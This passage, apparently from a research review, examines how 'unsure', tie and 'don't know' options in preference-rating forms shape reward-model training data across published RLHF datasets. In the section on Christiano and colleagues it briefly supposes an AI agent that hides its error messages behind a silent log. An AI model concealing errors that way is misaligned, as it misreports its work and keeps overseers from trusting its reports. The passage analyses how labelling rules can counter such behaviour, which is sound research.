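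A worker's attitude to risk also changes the threshold. Suppose a worker values money by its square root, so that four times the bonus feels only twice as good. If the minimum payment is zero, a threshold of two thirds becomes 82% for this worker, who will skip many questions the developer wanted answered. Shah and Zhou show how to adjust the payments if the developer knows how workers value money, but they think this is rarely necessary. Workers do tens or hundreds of tasks a day for a few tens of cents each, so luck soon averages out.

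The largest restriction is that gold questions need correct answers, which a pharmacist can supply for drug interactions but nobody can supply for which of two poems a reader should prefer. A developer who used the majority's preference as the correct answer would be paying raters to predict the majority, which would give raters with unusual preferences a reason to hide them.

### What an "unsure" answer reveals about the item

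Other researchers have tried to use the non-answers as training data. In *Learning with Unsure Responses*, Takeoka, Dong and Oyamada (2020) asked five people to label 400 photographs as "dog", "wolf" or "unsure". Not everyone labelled every photograph, and 223 of the 1,425 responses (15.6%) were "unsure".

The researchers expected "unsure" responses to cluster near the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from predicting "dog" to predicting "wolf". The 40% of photographs nearest the boundary received 51% of the "unsure" responses, so a photograph there was about 1.6 times as likely to get one as a photograph further away. The tendency is real but fairly weak, since the other photographs received almost half of the "unsure" responses.

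Their method adds a penalty to the usual training loss for each "unsure" item. If *f* is the classifier's score, positive for one animal and negative for the other, one version of the penalty is *f*², which pulls the score towards zero. Another version is

−log p − log(1 − p)

where *p* is the predicted probability of "wolf". This is exactly twice the cross-entropy loss for a label of one half, so it amounts to the half-vote rule with an adjustable weight. It makes sense for a photograph of a wolf-like dog. For drug advice that a pharmacist would find plainly dangerous, it would teach the model that the danger is uncertain because the raters knew nothing about drugs.

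Takeoka and colleagues compared their method with methods that discard "unsure" responses. The table gives F1 scores, which combine what fraction of a class's items the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. A perfect score is 1.

| Data | Discarding "unsure" | Learning from "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one rater, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.85 |
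| Photographs, one rater, support vector machine | 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Photographs, five raters | 0.60 | 0.62 to 0.63 |
| Handwritten digits, ten simulated raters | 0.82 | 0.90 to 0.93 |

The gains with real raters are small compared with the variation between runs, which was 0.04 to 0.08 for most of these scores. With five raters, no method could rank dogs against wolves much better than chance. The larger gain for simulated raters is weak evidence, because the team programmed the simulated raters to answer "unsure" on the items closest to the boundary, which is what their method assumes.

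*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) also treats "unsure" as a sign of a difficult item. In its study, 480 paid raters marked each possible digit in an image as "yes", "no" or "unsure". The paper argues that the "unsure" option doesn't encourage satisficing and that it identifies items that are also difficult for models. This conclusion is more optimistic than those of the household survey experiments, but the task is different. Almost everyone can read digits, so an "unsure" probably depends more on the image than on the rater.

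*Binary classification with ambiguous training data* (2020) concerns items that even experts find hard to label. It argues that these differ from ordinary unlabelled items, which may be easy. It also argues that they shouldn't form a third class, because the finished classifier still has to choose between the original two. The same reasoning applies to a reward model, which must score every answer. But "unsure" from general raters doesn't establish that experts would also struggle, which a developer has to know before treating an item as ambiguous.

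### What it reveals about the rater

In the dog and wolf task, one person answered "unsure" to 123 of the 400 photographs, while two others who saw all 400 did so 45 and 37 times. All three saw the same photographs, so these differences must come from the raters.

Takeoka and colleagues suggest treating raters with fewer "unsure" responses as experts and giving them more influence. Their example of a weight is

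total responses / ("unsure" responses + 1)

The rater with 123 "unsure" responses would get a weight of 3.2, and the one with 37 would get 10.5. A rater who guessed on all 400 photographs and never answered "unsure" would get 400. The formula therefore works only if raters are honest about what they don't know, and they would have a reason to guess instead if the weights affected their pay. Checking each rater's accuracy on gold questions would be a safer way to find experts.

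An earlier method, by Zhong, Tang and Zhou (2015), uses "unsure" responses to decide which questions to send to which raters. As the developer collects labels, the method fits a classifier and a model of when each rater is reliable. Each "unsure" response updates the reliability model, so the developer can avoid requests likely to produce another. A rater who is often unsure about drugs but not about tone would get more questions about tone. About 32% of the responses in the Twitter data that Zhong and colleagues used were "unsure". According to *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016), their experiments showed that offering the option improved label quality.

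This seems a better use of the responses than Takeoka and colleagues' weighting, because it doesn't penalise raters for admitting ignorance. It has a drawback when all the raters lack the same knowledge. If nobody in the pool can judge drug interactions, a method that avoids "unsure" responses will stop selecting questions about them, and the reward model will have the fewest labels where expert help is most needed.

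### Ten raters and 2,999 complaints

It is easier to separate difficult items from unsure raters when many raters see the same items. In a dataset that Totakura and colleagues published in 2026, ten people sorted the same consumer complaints into product categories and could abstain. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan analysed 2,999 of these complaints.

The raters answered between about 75% and 97% of the time. The difference could reflect knowledge, caution or effort, and the response rates alone don't show which. It can't be due to some raters getting easier complaints, since all ten saw the same ones.

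Raters also abstained more often on complaints that were harder to classify. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan measured difficulty by how evenly a classifier spread its probability over the categories. Raters abstained 2.8% of the time on the easiest tenth of complaints and 17.3% of the time on the hardest tenth.

Dropping the blanks would therefore skew the data toward easy complaints and responsive raters. For every 100 easy and 100 hard complaints that a rater sees, the developer would keep about 97 labels for the easy ones and 83 for the hard ones. The most responsive rater would contribute about 29% more labels than the least responsive. Both effects are moderate here, but they would be larger in a task where raters abstain more. Testing a model only on the answered items would also make it look more accurate than it is.

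Dropping the blanks could also bias the labels. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume that, for a given complaint, abstaining doesn't depend on its true category. If so, dropping blanks loses information about hard cases but doesn't favour one category over another. They don't test this assumption, and it could easily fail for comparisons of drug advice, where the raters who notice a complication may be the ones who skip.

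The number of raters who abstain on a complaint also helps a developer decide what to do next. If one abstains and the other nine agree, the complaint is probably clear and the developer can rely on the nine. If seven of the ten abstain, asking three more people from the same pool is unlikely to help. Shah and Zhou likewise suggest using skips to estimate each question's difficulty, so the developer can send the hardest ones to an expert or to more workers.

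### Choosing what to label next

Developers often can't afford to label everything, so they use active learning, in which the current model is used to choose which items go to raters next. A common method is entropy sampling, which picks the items where the model's predictions are most uncertain. If raters abstain most on the same items, the developer may pay for many requests that produce no label.

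Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan simulated raters who answered 40% of requests about random items but only 16% of requests about items at the decision boundary. After 900 requests, the raters had answered about 20% when entropy sampling chose the items. They had answered about 40% when the sampling method accounted for the chance of abstention, because such methods chose more items away from the boundary.

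The simplest such method multiplies the value of a label by the probability *r* that the rater will provide it. A second method also gives credit for what an abstention reveals. In simplified form, the value of a request is

r × (value of the label) + r(1 − r) × (value of seeing whether the rater answers)

The factor *r*(1 − *r*) is largest when the developer can't predict whether the rater will answer. It is 0.03 at the response rate for the easiest complaints and 0.14 at the rate for the hardest, so a response or abstention on a hard complaint can be more informative than one on an easy complaint.

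To see whether this helps with real abstentions, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan replayed the complaints data. Each method started with the same 300 requests and then chose up to 600 more. The method got the correct category whenever the rater had answered, even if the answer was wrong, and no label when the rater had abstained. The table shows the error rate on complaints held back for testing.

| Method | After 150 more requests | After 600 more requests |
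|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Entropy sampling | 24.6% | 23.5% |
| Value of the label, ignoring abstention | 25.8% | 23.2% |
| Value of the label × chance of an answer | 25.8% | 23.2% |
| Also learning from abstentions | 25.8% | 23.1% |

Entropy sampling, which ignores abstention, did best with few requests. With 600 requests, the method that learned from abstentions beat the one that allowed for them without learning from them by 0.12 percentage points, about one error in 900 test complaints. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but it was clear for only one of the ten raters individually. Nearly all of the improvement over random selection came from choosing useful complaints, and a method that ignored abstention achieved that improvement too.

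These raters answered most of the time, so there was little to gain. The simulation suggests that abstention matters more when raters seldom answer the hardest questions, which may be closer to how general raters judge medical advice. The replay also can't show whether the raters' answers were right. If many answers to hard complaints were wrong guesses, requesting more labels for those complaints would be less useful than the table suggests.

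### "I don't know" in six formats

Question format also affects how often people abstain. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six question formats on 360 paid participants, each format with an "I don't know" option. Half the participants judged computer-written summaries of news articles, and half judged colour adjustments to photographs. Each person used one format for several rounds, while a program used their feedback to produce new versions.

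The table shows estimates from the team's statistical model of how often a typical participant used "I don't know" per article in the news task. Each article took about seven rounds.

| Format | Uses of "I don't know" per article |
|---|---|
| Choose between two, ties allowed | 0.25 |
| Rate several on sliders | 0.24 |
| Rank several, no ties | 1.10 |
| Rank several, ties allowed | 0.18 |
| Rank several on a quality scale, ties allowed | 0.15 |

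The sixth format, a slider for a single summary, did not differ significantly from choosing between two or from rating several on sliders. Only ranking without ties stands out, with people using "I don't know" about six times as often as when they could rank items equally. The estimate is imprecise, but the difference is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). In the photograph task, people used it about twice as often when ties were not allowed, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.1).

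People who found two summaries equally good probably chose "I don't know" because the form had no option for a tie. In the British survey on nanotechnology and genetically modified food, people did the opposite and chose "neither" when they had no opinion. If a form lacks either a tie option or an "I don't know" option, some people will use the other in its place. A developer who counts "I don't know" responses on a form without a tie option will therefore overestimate how many raters didn't know.

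Ou and colleagues asked participants whether the option had helped them give more precise feedback, and average agreement was below 50 out of 100 for both tasks in all five formats in the table. Participants could read the summaries and see the photographs, and they were judging them partly by taste, so they may seldom have lacked information. In the formats where people chose or ranked, the program couldn't model ties or "I don't know" answers, so the team discarded both.

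Ou and colleagues also tested whether people treat "I don't know" and the middle of a scale as the same thing. In formats without a tie option, they compared participants' use of the button with their use of the slider's midpoint and found no significant difference (p = 0.22). This result is inconclusive, though they took it as support for earlier work that treated the two as equivalent. The Bayes factor of 0.64 means the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, and the 95% interval for the size of the difference ranged from none to large.

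Even if people used two responses exactly equally often, they could mean different things by them. Ou and colleagues recommend offering separate ways to report a tie and an "I don't know", since a slider left in the middle may only mean that the person didn't know how to express their opinion.

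## The answer options in published preference datasets

Christiano and colleagues offered separate buttons for ties and non-answers in 2017, but most of the language-model datasets that followed combined the two or left out at least one.

### Two buttons in 2017

Christiano and colleagues had raters use the arrow keys to compare two clips of a robot or an Atari game. The left and right keys chose a clip, up meant "tie", and down meant "can't tell". The researchers told raters to press "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate.

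The difference matters in one of the robot tasks, balancing a pendulum. Raters were told to expect many ties, because the pendulum had often fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", because it had often moved off the screen. Half a vote for each clip is a sensible label when both pendulums have fallen, since the outcomes are equally bad. But pendulums that are off the screen could be in quite different positions, and half-votes would train the reward model to treat the clips as equal when no rater could see whether they were.

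Some of the instructions told raters to give a definite answer even when they were uncertain. If one clip showed an upright pendulum and the pendulum wasn't visible in the other, raters had to prefer the first. In the Atari games, they had to treat a clip as "definitely bad" if it might contain a frame of the player dying. Under rules like these, raters count doubt against behaviour they can't check. In the earlier example of an agent that hides its error messages, raters following a similar rule would give the silent log a low score. This would discourage hiding but also penalise an agent whose log was short for innocent reasons.

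Unlike the robot instructions, the Atari instructions also asked raters to minimise "can't tell" answers unless they were truly confused. To reduce confusion, the team had raters first play each game for five minutes. Raters took an average of three to five seconds per comparison, so they had little time to think about which kind of uncertainty they felt.

Even this form had no separate button for incomparable pairs. According to the paper, the team left out pairs that raters were "unable to compare", which could include pairs that a rater fully understood but couldn't rank. Such pairs were probably rare with pendulums, which raters judged on one criterion. They are more likely with chatbot answers that differ in both accuracy and tone.

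### One scale for ties and doubts

Language-model developers mostly asked raters to compare each pair of answers on a single scale. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a nine-point scale. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used a five-point scale to train a model that answers questions by searching the web. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) asked people to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. According to Lambert, its scale had eight points. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) made raters choose an answer and then say how much better it was.

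The last column of the table is an inference from the options, since none of these projects reported where unsure raters went.

| Project | Options | Use in training | Likely response from a rater who can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Left, right, "tie", "can't tell" | Tie = half a vote each; "can't tell" left out | "Can't tell" |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Nine levels of confidence that one summary is better | Low-confidence choices kept | Low confidence |
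| Nakano and colleagues | "Much better" or "better" for either answer, "equally good" | "Much better" = "better"; tie = half a vote each | "Equally good" |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Eight points, no middle | Reduced to one answer or the other | A guess near the middle |
| *Llama 2* | A choice, then one of four strengths, the lowest "negligibly better / unsure" | Full vote for the chosen answer | "Negligibly better / unsure" |
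| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | A choice, then one of four strengths, the lowest "marginally better" | Two strongest levels kept, the others discarded | "Marginally better" |

None of the last five scales has a point that means only "I can't judge this".

The 2020 scale measures confidence, while the others measure how much better one answer is. Suppose one rater is certain that answer A is slightly clearer, and another suspects that answer B contains a lethal drug error but can't check. The first rater belongs near the end of a confidence scale but near the middle of a scale that measures the size of the difference. The second belongs near the middle of the confidence scale and has no obvious place on the other. A confidence scale is therefore better at recording ignorance, although a low value can still come from someone who knows the subject and sees two equally good summaries.

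For each rater, OpenAI's summarisation team also estimated the confidence level above which the rater's choices should agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time. It used only choices above that level to select reward models. Setting a separate level for each rater allows for the possibility that one rater's 7 is as reliable as another's 9. In training, however, the team kept low-confidence choices because leaving them out made reward models less accurate.

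Nakano and colleagues made the question easier by asking raters whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim. They thought that researching whether the claim was true would be difficult and subjective. A rater with no medical training can often check that a cited page says two drugs are safe together without knowing whether the page is right. This reduces non-answers, but it trains the reward model on support, which is only part of accuracy.

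The form initially let raters flag a question that made no sense or that nobody should answer, and skip the rest of the comparison. Towards the end of the project, the team removed the flags because raters seemed to be overusing them. The flags were meant for faults in the question, not for raters who understood the question but couldn't judge the answers. Some of those raters may have used them anyway for lack of a better option, but the flags alone can't show how many.

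The treatment of ties also affects how reliable the ratings appear. The summarisation team excluded comparisons from its agreement rate if either person was indifferent, while Nakano and colleagues counted a comparison as 50% agreement if one person called a tie and the other had a preference. Suppose two raters both take a side on 60% of pairs and agree on 80% of those, while exactly one of them calls a tie on each of the remaining pairs. The first rule gives 80% agreement and the second gives 68%. The two projects reported almost the same agreement between raters and researchers, 73% and 74%, but these figures measure different things because the projects treated ties differently.

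### "Negligibly better / unsure"

*Llama 2* put a small difference and a lack of knowledge into one label. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons with this form and used the strength of each preference to set a margin, *m*, in the training loss:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(chosen score − rejected score − m))]

With a margin of 3, training keeps strongly widening the score gap until the chosen answer scores well over 3 points higher than the rejected one. Meta tried a set of small margins and a set of large ones, and gave "negligibly better / unsure" a margin of zero in both.

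| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large margin | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Push on two equal scores, large margin | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Accuracy of safety model on safety comparisons | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

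A margin of zero turns the formula back into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the comparison still counts as a full vote for the chosen answer rather than having zero weight. The third row shows how steeply the loss falls as two equal scores move apart. An "unsure" choice pushes them apart just over half as hard as a "significantly better" one, whereas half a vote for each answer would leave them equal.

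Meta's two reward models predicted the chosen answer in this category only 52.2% to 55.3% of the time, depending on the model and test set, compared with 50% for random guessing. The helpfulness model's 54.7% could mean that raters chose at random about 57% of the time and that their other choices were as predictable as "slightly better" choices. It could equally mean that no raters guessed and that they had real but weak preferences the model couldn't predict. Separate labels for uncertainty and weak preferences would have given Meta some evidence about which explanation was right.

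The same ambiguity affects a trend in the data. Over 14 weekly batches, the share of comparisons with weak or unsure preferences rose sharply. Meta attributed this to its improving models, which produced more pairs of equally good answers. This is plausible, but Meta also deliberately moved raters from simple prompts to complex ones and added more raters, while the average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens (word fragments). Harder material could have left more raters unable to judge. A developer would want to collect more varied answers if the answers were equally good, but hire specialists if the raters couldn't judge them.

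In the safety data, raters also labelled whether both responses in each pair were safe, both were unsafe, or only the preferred one was safe. Meta left out pairs in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. No label let a rater say "I can't tell whether this is safe", though a general rater probably couldn't tell when reading advice about two unfamiliar drugs.

For Llama 3, Meta removed the word "unsure" and called the lowest level "marginally better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained only on "significantly better" and "better" pairs and discarded those with similar responses. This excludes an unsure rater's guess if the rater marks the preference as weak. However, it keeps guesses marked as strong preferences and discards the ratings of experts who correctly see a small difference.

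Discarding weak preferences could also remove difficult subjects. Meta made its prompts more complex as the model improved, and if raters reported weaker preferences on prompts they found hard to judge, discarding weak preferences would have removed those prompts most often. Meta had this problem with a different filter. It kept coding examples only if an AI model gave them a perfect score, which disproportionately removed challenging prompts and initially made the trained model worse.

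Liu, Pan and colleagues criticise Meta for wasting ratings it had paid for. They propose coding a five-level scale as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This gives each label a clear numerical meaning, but a rater who doesn't know what other people would prefer may still choose 0.5, just as survey respondents answer "50%" when they don't know.

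### When "hard to check" means "wrong"

In some datasets, a "neutral" label is a definite judgement, although it looks like a non-answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes PRM800K, in which raters labelled individual steps of solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step had to be reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative.

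A correct step that takes a long calculation to verify therefore gets a negative label, just as a mistake does. This is the rule that counts "don't know" as "harmful" in the example of 100 raters. In the project's second phase, the task ended at the first negative step, so one hard-to-check step could also leave the rest of a solution unlabeled. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a more explicit version of this rule, with instructions to mark a step "BAD" if verifying it requires extensive effort.

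Giving the same low rating to false steps and steps that are too laborious to check rewards models for showing their work in small steps, so it may suit a developer who wants solutions that people can follow. But a low score from a reward model trained on these labels could mean either "false" or "too laborious to check". If a developer later used the model to search for mistakes, it would also flag correct steps that are hard to check.

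Another approach is to ask raters about evidence before asking for a preference. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) shows rating screens for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow on which raters first judged whether a reply needed external knowledge. If a response included evidence, they then marked whether it was plausible and supported. If it did not, they marked whether it was plausible and could be supported. Because this method separates "plausible" from "supported", it comes closer to recording the weight of evidence than any of the preference scales above, though it describes the evidence in the response and not what the rater knows.

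### Current practice

According to Lambert, NVIDIA has released the largest recent human preference datasets for AI models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave raters six levels of preference, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction. They offered no tie, to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. A seventh option, "neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. Raters could also skip tasks that they couldn't rate effectively.

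In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the same seven options for more than 40,000 comparisons and hired raters who were more likely to know the answers. Science and maths raters needed a relevant degree, and code raters needed software engineering experience. The instructions encouraged raters to check facts online but banned AI tools. For medical advice, hiring people who can judge it is more useful than a perfectly designed "don't know" button, although even specialists will meet questions outside their field.

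In both datasets, three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. It removed pairs if those three ratings were more than 2 points apart. An overall score could still be zero. For example, ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero. The team didn't train on pairs with an overall score of zero, which made up 22% of the samples in the 2024 dataset.

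This rule removes many uncertain pairs, but its effect on guesses depends heavily on the number of raters. Suppose nobody can judge a pair and each rater marks one response "slightly better" at random.

| Raters | Chance that the guesses produce a preference for training |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% |

If three raters guess between the two slight preferences, the pair is kept only when all three agree. With five raters, at least three always choose the same side, so the three most similar ratings are identical and the pair enters the data as a slight preference. Adding raters therefore makes pure guesses more likely to survive, even though it should make a dataset more reliable. Selecting the ratings that agree also automatically raises the reported agreement. In the 2024 dataset, a standard agreement measure on which 1 is perfect rose from 0.49 for the raw ratings to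 0.88 after all the filtering.

The 2025 release includes the zero-score pairs, described as "A = B". The form had no tie option, so no rater could have given that answer, and every zero comes from raters who chose opposite sides. A researcher who used these pairs to train a model on ties would be training it on disagreements, some of them between people who were guessing.

The choice of labelling company may affect the answers too. In the 2025 dataset, raters managed by Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences, while those managed by Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters to give stronger judgements. They also point out that Translated's raters, who handled the languages other than English, may have had easier prompts with smaller differences between responses. If training is the cause, a rule that discards weak preferences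 partly selects for how a company trains its raters.

The smaller dataset in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does offer a tie. Its 87 participants compared answers that used personal information with answers that didn't, for questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The scale ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle and no "can't tell" option. Of the 821 judgements left after quality checks, 148 (18%) were ties. The team used only the 291 "much better" judgements, just over a third of the data, for its reward model.

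The reason was a small consistency test in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 74% of cases where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17). Even if it is real, it doesn't show whether people who said "slightly better" had a weak preference or none, because either would make them inconsistent. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they probably had the relevant knowledge more often than hired raters would.

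The public voting site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets visitors call a tie between two models and has also offered a "both are bad" button. Like "neither response is valid", that button records a judgement about quality. A visitor who can't judge can leave without voting. This is probably more honest than a forced guess, but it leaves no count of the people who didn't know.

Developers publish very little about the data behind commercial models. Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Contracts with labelling companies often prohibit releasing the data by default. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, so the design of feedback forms still matters. Outsiders can't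 check whether those specialists have a "can't tell" button or what happens when they press it. It is also unknown how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

### Why developers merge the options

Developers have practical reasons for using fewer options. A form that asks only which response is better and by how much is quick to explain to thousands of raters, and every answer fits the standard loss. Developers often care more about speed than the quality of each label. The summarisation team found that taking the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

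Raters who can easily skip a question can also withhold useful judgements. Nakano and colleagues removed their question flags for this reason, and the household survey experiments partly support the concern that people use "no opinion" to avoid thinking. The summarisation team's experience with low-confidence choices suggests that at least some hesitant raters know something. This is weaker evidence for requiring an answer from people who know nothing, because the team's raters could check each summary against the original text.

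Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offer another argument for forced choices. Even when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The team takes this as a sign that comparisons pick up differences too fine for separate scores. Some of these preferences are surely real, but under the team's averaging rule, random guesses would look consistent at least 25% of the time with three raters, and more often with four or five. The 45.5% figure therefore doesn't establish how many of the preferences reflect real differences.

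These arguments justify asking raters to choose an answer, but not combining "negligibly better" and "unsure" in one label. Llama 2's raters already had to pick one of four strengths of preference, so splitting the lowest into two options would have taken no extra click. Meta could still have given both a margin of zero. Raters couldn't have used "unsure" to skip work, because they would still have had to choose an answer first.

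## Re-analyses of ratings already collected

Most published preference datasets came from forms without a "don't know" option, and developers can rarely ask raters later what they meant. But some raters scored the same text twice, or scored two texts with nearly the same meaning. Someone who scored a reply 10 and later 100 probably had no settled judgement of it, so researchers have searched old ratings for such contradictions.

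### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had 1,500 people chat with AI models and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100. PluriHarms contains all 15,000 possible ratings, so anyone who had no idea still gave a number.

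Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to represent the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers. They then paired prompts rated by the same person if the similarity between their lists was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within raters.

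| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

Both percentages include differences that raters had good reason to make. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies as well as identical prompts. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one reply better.

The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the team judged one prompt to be more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater had scored that prompt over 15 points higher, which the team's later analysis counts as consistent. Counting these cases as consistent lowers the inconsistent share from 35.7% to about 20%.

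The paper also gives a much higher figure, 54.9%, for PRISM, based on 43,933 pairs. This count probably matches only the prompts and ignores the replies. PRISM raters saw replies from up to four models to their opening prompt, so anyone who liked one reply and disliked another would look inconsistent.

### Forty-four identical repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

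| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

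The team selected these cases for their large gaps, so the 57% doesn't estimate how many ratings are non-attitudes. Kirk and colleagues give a better idea of how common such gaps are. They looked at every case, whatever the gap, in which different models happened to give a rater the same reply to the same prompt, and also found 44. Half of the gaps were at most 1 point, three-quarters were at most about 6, and the average was 5.8. When different people rated the same reply to the same prompt, their scores spanned 35 points on average. The same person usually gives identical replies similar scores, at least when the replies appear together, as most of these did.

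Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' repeats may also have been identical replies on the screen together, because after the opening turn PRISM raters saw two replies at a time from the same model. The gap between the two scores would then show how someone used two sliders, not how their view changed over time. Four of the team's nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would also produce if it started in the middle.

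The classification depends heavily on what the conversation was about. For each case, the team asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and other small talk as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight with factual questions, but none of the 18 about opinions, values or writing tasks. This pattern is largely a result of using content to assign the categories, though the team cites it as evidence that they are meaningful.

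Most of these non-attitudes also probably don't come from ignorance. Judging a greeting takes no special knowledge, so a rater who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 is more likely to have no opinion or to be paying little attention. The factual questions are closer to the drug example. One rater gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether people can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find). That rater may not have known whether the explanation was right, but none of the four classes covers missing knowledge.

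### Technical wording and inattention

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs were the same request worded two ways. The share of raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points varied widely among these three pairs.

| Request | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% |

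One rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to raters constructing their preferences from the surface wording, but ignorance would explain them equally well. One version mentions ignoring alarms, which anyone can recognise as dangerous, while the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms. The first averaged 80 and the second 65, as one would expect if some raters didn't understand what the shutdown mechanisms were for.

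A simpler objection is that inconsistent raters weren't paying attention, so clearer instructions or better screening would solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and content, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain.

The three pairs partly support this reply. Careless raters should also have contradicted themselves about Goldman Sachs, yet few did. But raters can see at a glance that a question about executives' degrees is harmless, while the technical requests need careful reading, so carelessness could still cause more contradictions there. The team itself thinks raters who gave high scores to replies that only repeated the user's words probably hadn't read those replies. Old ratings alone can't show whether a rater didn't read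 the request or read it and didn't understand it.

### Lower harm scores from less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms raters in half by consistency. The less consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. They conclude that inconsistent ratings tend to be more permissive and don't cancel out like random noise.

This analysis measured consistency without any repeated or equivalent prompts. It sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

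inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

A rater who scores everything within a theme about the same gets a low inconsistency value. But Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should often give different scores within a theme. Suppose five privacy requests run from trivial to serious. A rater who reacts to the topic scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, while a rater who reacts to the details scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, inconsistency is 0.01 for the first rater and 0.8 for the second. The second rater, who draws finer distinctions, looks less reliable and has the lower average. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect two reasonable ways of judging harm.

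Filtering out inconsistent raters would also shift average scores by less than the "over 13 points" given in the paper's summary. That figure, 13.2, is the gap between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves. The overall average lies midway between them, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

The team then simulated small datasets by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority verdict, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's main figure, that filtering changes 18.6% of verdicts, is probably the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Drawing from a random half of the raters would change some verdicts too, especially as Li and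 colleagues chose many borderline prompts, but the simulation didn't include that comparison.

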